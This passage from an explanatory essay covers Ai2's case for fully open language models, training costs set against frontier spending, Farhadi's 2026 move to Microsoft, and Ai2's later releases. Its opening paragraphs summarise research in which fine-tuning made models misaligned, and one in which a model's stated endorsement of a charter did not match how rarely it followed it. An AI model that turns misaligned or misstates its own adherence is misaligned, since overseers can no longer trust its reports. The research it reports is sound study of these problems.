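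Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill they were teaching. With the open models, they could also save checkpoints during fine-tuning, which OpenAI's service did not allow. The checkpoints showed that models usually learned the coding task first and became misaligned later. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment altogether and kept at least 90% of the skill. Stopping early required the weights but not the original training data.

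Companies can study the internal workings of their own closed models. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, that one internal feature of a model responded to eyes in pictures made of typed characters, in code that draws images and in prose in several languages. The finding explains only a little, but it is progress in understanding a closed model.

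Farhadi could have better defended a narrower claim, that outsiders cannot trace a closed model's behaviour back to the data that produced it. In the dispatcher experiment, for example, Baines and colleagues asked the models about the charter in conversation, and the one that followed it 90% of the time endorsed it about as much as the one that followed it 13% of the time. An outsider could detect the difference by giving both models dispatching decisions to make, even through a closed service, but would need the training data to find the 164 examples responsible for it.

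## Whether a nonprofit can keep building fully open models

Outsiders can trace a model's behaviour to its training data only if somebody pays to train the model and then publishes the data. Ai2 relies on donations and grants to do this, and critics doubt that they will be enough. The leading AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing power and earn much of that back by selling access to their models, which is hard for a developer that gives its models away. A nonprofit therefore risks falling further behind each year and losing its researchers to organisations with more computing power.

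Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, came close to arguing that a nonprofit cannot keep building fully open models when he explained Farhadi's departure in March 2026. He told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to weigh whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money. Farhadi does not appear to have replied. Farhadi's own two arguments about cost date from 2023 and 2025, and he made one to investors and founders and the other on a podcast.

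### The grant beside frontier spending

In August 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, and the chip maker Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, to build open models for scientific research, GeekWire reported. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is about $49 million a day, so Ai2's entire five-year award would cover about three days of Anthropic's spending.

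The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic also uses its computers to serve customers, but even if only a tenth of the money went on training, a year of the grant would pay for just six days of it. Anthropic took in $16.286 billion of revenue in those six months, so its customers help pay for the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

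Ai2's main donor, the Fund for Science and Technology, could not close the gap either. The foundation, set up under Paul Allen's instructions, has $3.1 billion, enough to cover about nine weeks of Anthropic's computing bill.

Models of Olmo's size are another matter. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed to train a model is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and about 6 trillion tokens, this gives about 1.2 trillion trillion operations. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the main training run takes 800,000 chip-hours and costs about $1.6 million. The speed and price are assumptions, and the total leaves out salaries and trial runs, but by this estimate the grant would easily cover such a model. A model four times as large, trained on four times as much text, would cost 16 times as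 much, or about $26 million, which is most of a year's grant.

The objection is very strong against a nonprofit that wants to build frontier models but fairly weak against one that wants to build models like Olmo 3.

### Sharing the cost

Farhadi first argued that openness saves other people money. In the October 2023 keynote that Madrona transcribed, he said he wanted people to build on published models instead of repeating the experiments behind them.

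Suppose five groups each want a similar model, finding the recipe takes $10 million of experiments, and the final training run costs $2 million. If each group works in secret, they spend $60 million in total. If one publishes its recipe and the others use it, they spend $20 million.

That saves the field a lot of money, but the group that publishes still spends $12 million, and its own costs fall only if others publish useful work in return. A donor who cares about the whole field may still think the money is well spent.

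In its August 2026 newsletter, Ai2 described how researchers at the University of Southern Denmark had extended its FlexOlmo design for a national project on Danish language models. They replaced most of its full-size components with much smaller add-ons so that the model could run on consumer hardware. Ai2, which had paid for the original design, can now use the improvement.

Farhadi also suggested in the keynote that developers could make new models out of old ones. His example was the "model soup", in which researchers average the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one model. Running ten models together takes ten times as much compute as running one, but the averaged model takes no more than any of the ten. He speculated that people might eventually produce many models through this kind of arithmetic on weights, with little new training. But somebody still has to train the original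 model, and he told a questioner that the method doesn't work across different architectures.

Ai2 built its largest model, Tülu 3 405B, by further training Meta's Llama. The Associated Press described the model as rivalling OpenAI and DeepSeek models on several benchmarks. Ai2 got a model with 405 billion weights without paying to pretrain one, but it could not publish Llama's pretraining data, so here it gave up full openness to get scale.

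### Whether communal effort beats money

In February 2025, after DeepSeek's success, Farhadi argued that openness also speeds up progress. He told GeekWire that however much money a country invests, "without communal, global efforts, you're not going to be as fast". Ai2 and DeepSeek were arguably an example. Ai2's Tülu 3 used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's approach shared elements with this method, and Ai2 was by then learning from DeepSeek.

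The two had shared mostly methods and weights. DeepSeek kept its training data private, so its success is better evidence for publishing methods than for publishing everything. And because DeepSeek is a company, its success does not show that a nonprofit can keep up.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and on Olmo's post-training (the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant), gave a less optimistic account when he left Ai2 around June 2026. He wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the institute had been too slow to react to reasoning models, although it had been doing similar work in Tülu 3. Ai2 had hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025 but released it in November. He thought fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further behind.

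Ai2 had one of the important ideas early, but others made faster use of it, which is awkward for Farhadi's claim about speed. He could answer that he meant the speed of the whole field, which did benefit. But Ai2 would still be doing early work that richer developers turn into better models.

Olmo 3 is better evidence for him. Ai2 said that it came close to Qwen 3 32B, Alibaba's model of the same size, with about a sixth of the training tokens. By the rule of thumb above, it also used about a sixth of the computing. At the same assumed prices, Alibaba's run would have cost nearly $10 million. The scores were mixed, but a small institute had clearly used its money efficiently.

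Some of that efficiency came from other developers' spending. When Olmo 3 came out, Lambert wrote on his Interconnects site that Ai2 had "distilled" the Instruct and Think versions from leading models, both open and closed, meaning it had trained them partly on text those models produced. The token count leaves out what the other developers spent on their models. This fits Farhadi's view that progress is communal, but some of the contributors were closed companies. If a nonprofit's efficiency depends on having better models to learn from, it can help the nonprofit follow the frontier at low cost but not reach it.

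Lambert doubted that Ai2 had even kept close to the frontier. He described its models as far behind in performance, including against others of their size. He thought they mattered as research infrastructure, because a public recipe lets many outside researchers ask precise questions about training. Ai2 has continued to make training more efficient. According to labindex, an online index of AI developers, Olmo Hybrid, released in March 2026, matched Olmo 3's quality with 35% fewer tokens.

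### The departures of 2026

Ai2 announced Farhadi's departure on 12 March 2026. Hilf said that he and Farhadi had discussed it for about six months, and that Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier of large-scale AI. According to Hilf, Ai2 had full funding for all its 2026 programmes, and Farhadi had wanted to make sure of that before he left. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, also left.

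Later that month GeekWire reported that both were joining Microsoft, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's Molmo models, which work with images as well as text. The three researchers kept their posts at the University of Washington. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 people at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. One was Dirk Groeneveld, the first author of the original OLMo paper. Ai2, which had a staff of about 200, called this "a small number of departures", but these people were some of the hardest to replace.

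A change in funding may have contributed. GeekWire reported in 2023 that Ai2 and Allen's estate were drawing up a ten-year plan, on the assumption that the estate's contributions and Ai2's own fundraising would both grow. The Fund for Science and Technology later became the main backer. In March 2026 people familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its general annual support with funding for which Ai2 would submit proposals. They expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund's spokesperson said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader strategy.

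If those unnamed sources are right, who funds an institute matters as much as how large its budget is. An institute can have enough money to train a 32-billion-parameter model but be unable to do so because its donor would rather fund conservation or medicine.

Industry attracts researchers with money as well as computing power. Lambert wrote that many who would once have become professors now felt they had to follow the money, and that he had nearly joined industry himself. He blamed a system that gives scientists too little support for work in the public interest, not the researchers who left.

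### Farhadi at Microsoft

When Farhadi joined Microsoft, he wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "all the pieces to win in this AI race", including data, infrastructure and large business customers. In his August interview with GeekWire, he again called himself an advocate of open source. He said the industry had changed since his time at Ai2, with more credible Western open-source models and businesses forming around them. He did not rule out Microsoft openly releasing a whole model or just its weights.

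His team's models are not currently open. They include MAI-Code-Flash for programming, MAI-Cyber-Flash for cybersecurity and MAI-Image for pictures. Xu Chao of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported from a Stanford class that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described the company's seven latest models as having licensed weights, which other companies can train further in private. This gives customers more than a closed service does, but licensing the weights to customers does not make them public.

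Farhadi's view of data has also changed in emphasis. When he ran Ai2, he said companies kept their training data secret partly because they believed it was their intellectual property. In August he said, "We all thought that IP is your data", and added that a company's way of working is intellectual property too. His team now helps customers adapt models without exposing their data or their way of working. Much of this is easy to reconcile with what he said before. The Mayo Clinic, for instance, is working with Microsoft on a model based on its own clinical data, and Farhadi never suggested that hospitals should publish patients' records. But he used to press model developers to disclose their data and methods, and he now leads a developer that mostly doesn't disclose its own.

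Farhadi's move is good evidence for the objection about cost. He knew Ai2's finances and abilities as well as anyone, and he left to work at a larger scale even though its programmes for the year had funding. However, this account of his motives comes from Hilf. Farhadi said in his parting statement that Ai2 was entering its next phase "from a position of real strength".

Farhadi's move to a closed employer doesn't show whether he was right about safety. Researchers still need training data to trace a model's behaviour to its source, and he has not withdrawn that argument. His published remarks since March don't make clear whether he changed his mind or accepted a closed employer so that he could work on larger models. The move does give some reason to doubt that what researchers learn from small open models holds for the most capable ones, since he evidently thought that some of the work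 he wanted to do required a bigger model. But that work may have had little to do with safety.

### Ai2 since March 2026

Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, took over as interim chief executive, as he had in 2022. AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, a profile written in or after August 2026, still gives him that title, and Ai2 does not appear to have named a permanent successor. Noah Smith, a senior research director, leads the project that the NSF and Nvidia fund. In May, GeekWire reported that the project had its first computing cluster running near Austin, Texas, and had already contributed to a Molmo model that understands video and to a more efficient design for Olmo.

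The institute has kept publishing. Ai2's news page lists releases in satellite imagery, robotics and scientific research in the autumn of 2026, and the institute brought out four more in the week of 30 November. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presents an agent that searches for information and writes up what it finds. Ai2's *Molmo 3* describes models that judge distance and position in images. These are some of the recent models:

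| Model | Released | Weights | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstaBrief | October 2026 | 8 billion | Scientific reports with citations |
| Olmicro | 30 November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Studying how models learn |
| DR Tulu 2 | 1 December 2026 | 4 billion | Research agent |
| Molmo 3 | 3 December 2026 | 4 billion and 8 billion | Images, video and 3D space |

All of these are much smaller than Olmo 3, and Ai2 does not appear to have released a new general language model of that size since Farhadi left. It describes AstaBrief as "open-weights", a weaker claim than it makes for Olmo. But Ai2 has continued some work on larger models. In October it released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which save computing by using only some of their weights for each token.

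Small models can also be very good at particular jobs. Ai2 reports that Molmo 3 beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at estimating how far away a point in an image is and which way a surface faces. Farhadi and Lambert now agree that such models make commercial sense. Farhadi said in August that a narrower model that does a job equally well at a fraction of the cost is "a no-brainer", and Lambert wants to build mid-sized open models that beat rivals on price at specific tasks. Specialising gives a nonprofit a sensible way to compete, but it helps the safety argument less, because a model that excels at judging distances may share few of the behaviours that worry people in frontier systems.

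### Who else could pay

Ai2 is looking for more partners, and its recent job advertisement, *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation*, is for someone to develop how it finds and chooses them. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for open climate work. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has roughly tripled Ai2's storage there to nearly two petabytes. This support is useful, but the Google money is for climate models, and storage doesn't provide the computing power needed to train models.

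Nvidia has a commercial reason to pay for open models. Lambert argues that open models help prevent a few large customers from dominating AI and then designing their own chips. But in a November 2026 episode of his podcast, *Interconnects*, he called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "a major setback" for American open models. The five-year grant protects Ai2 for now, though its renewal could depend on people with different priorities.

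Governments could also fund fully open models. Abu Dhabi, whose AI institutes run largely on state money, produced some in September 2026, and Switzerland's public universities built Apertus. A wealthy state can pay for larger training runs than most charities can, without needing to sell access to recover the cost. But it can stop publishing if it decides that a model is too valuable or too dangerous to share. Farhadi's case requires only that somebody, not necessarily Ai2 or another nonprofit, keeps paying for fully open models worth studying.
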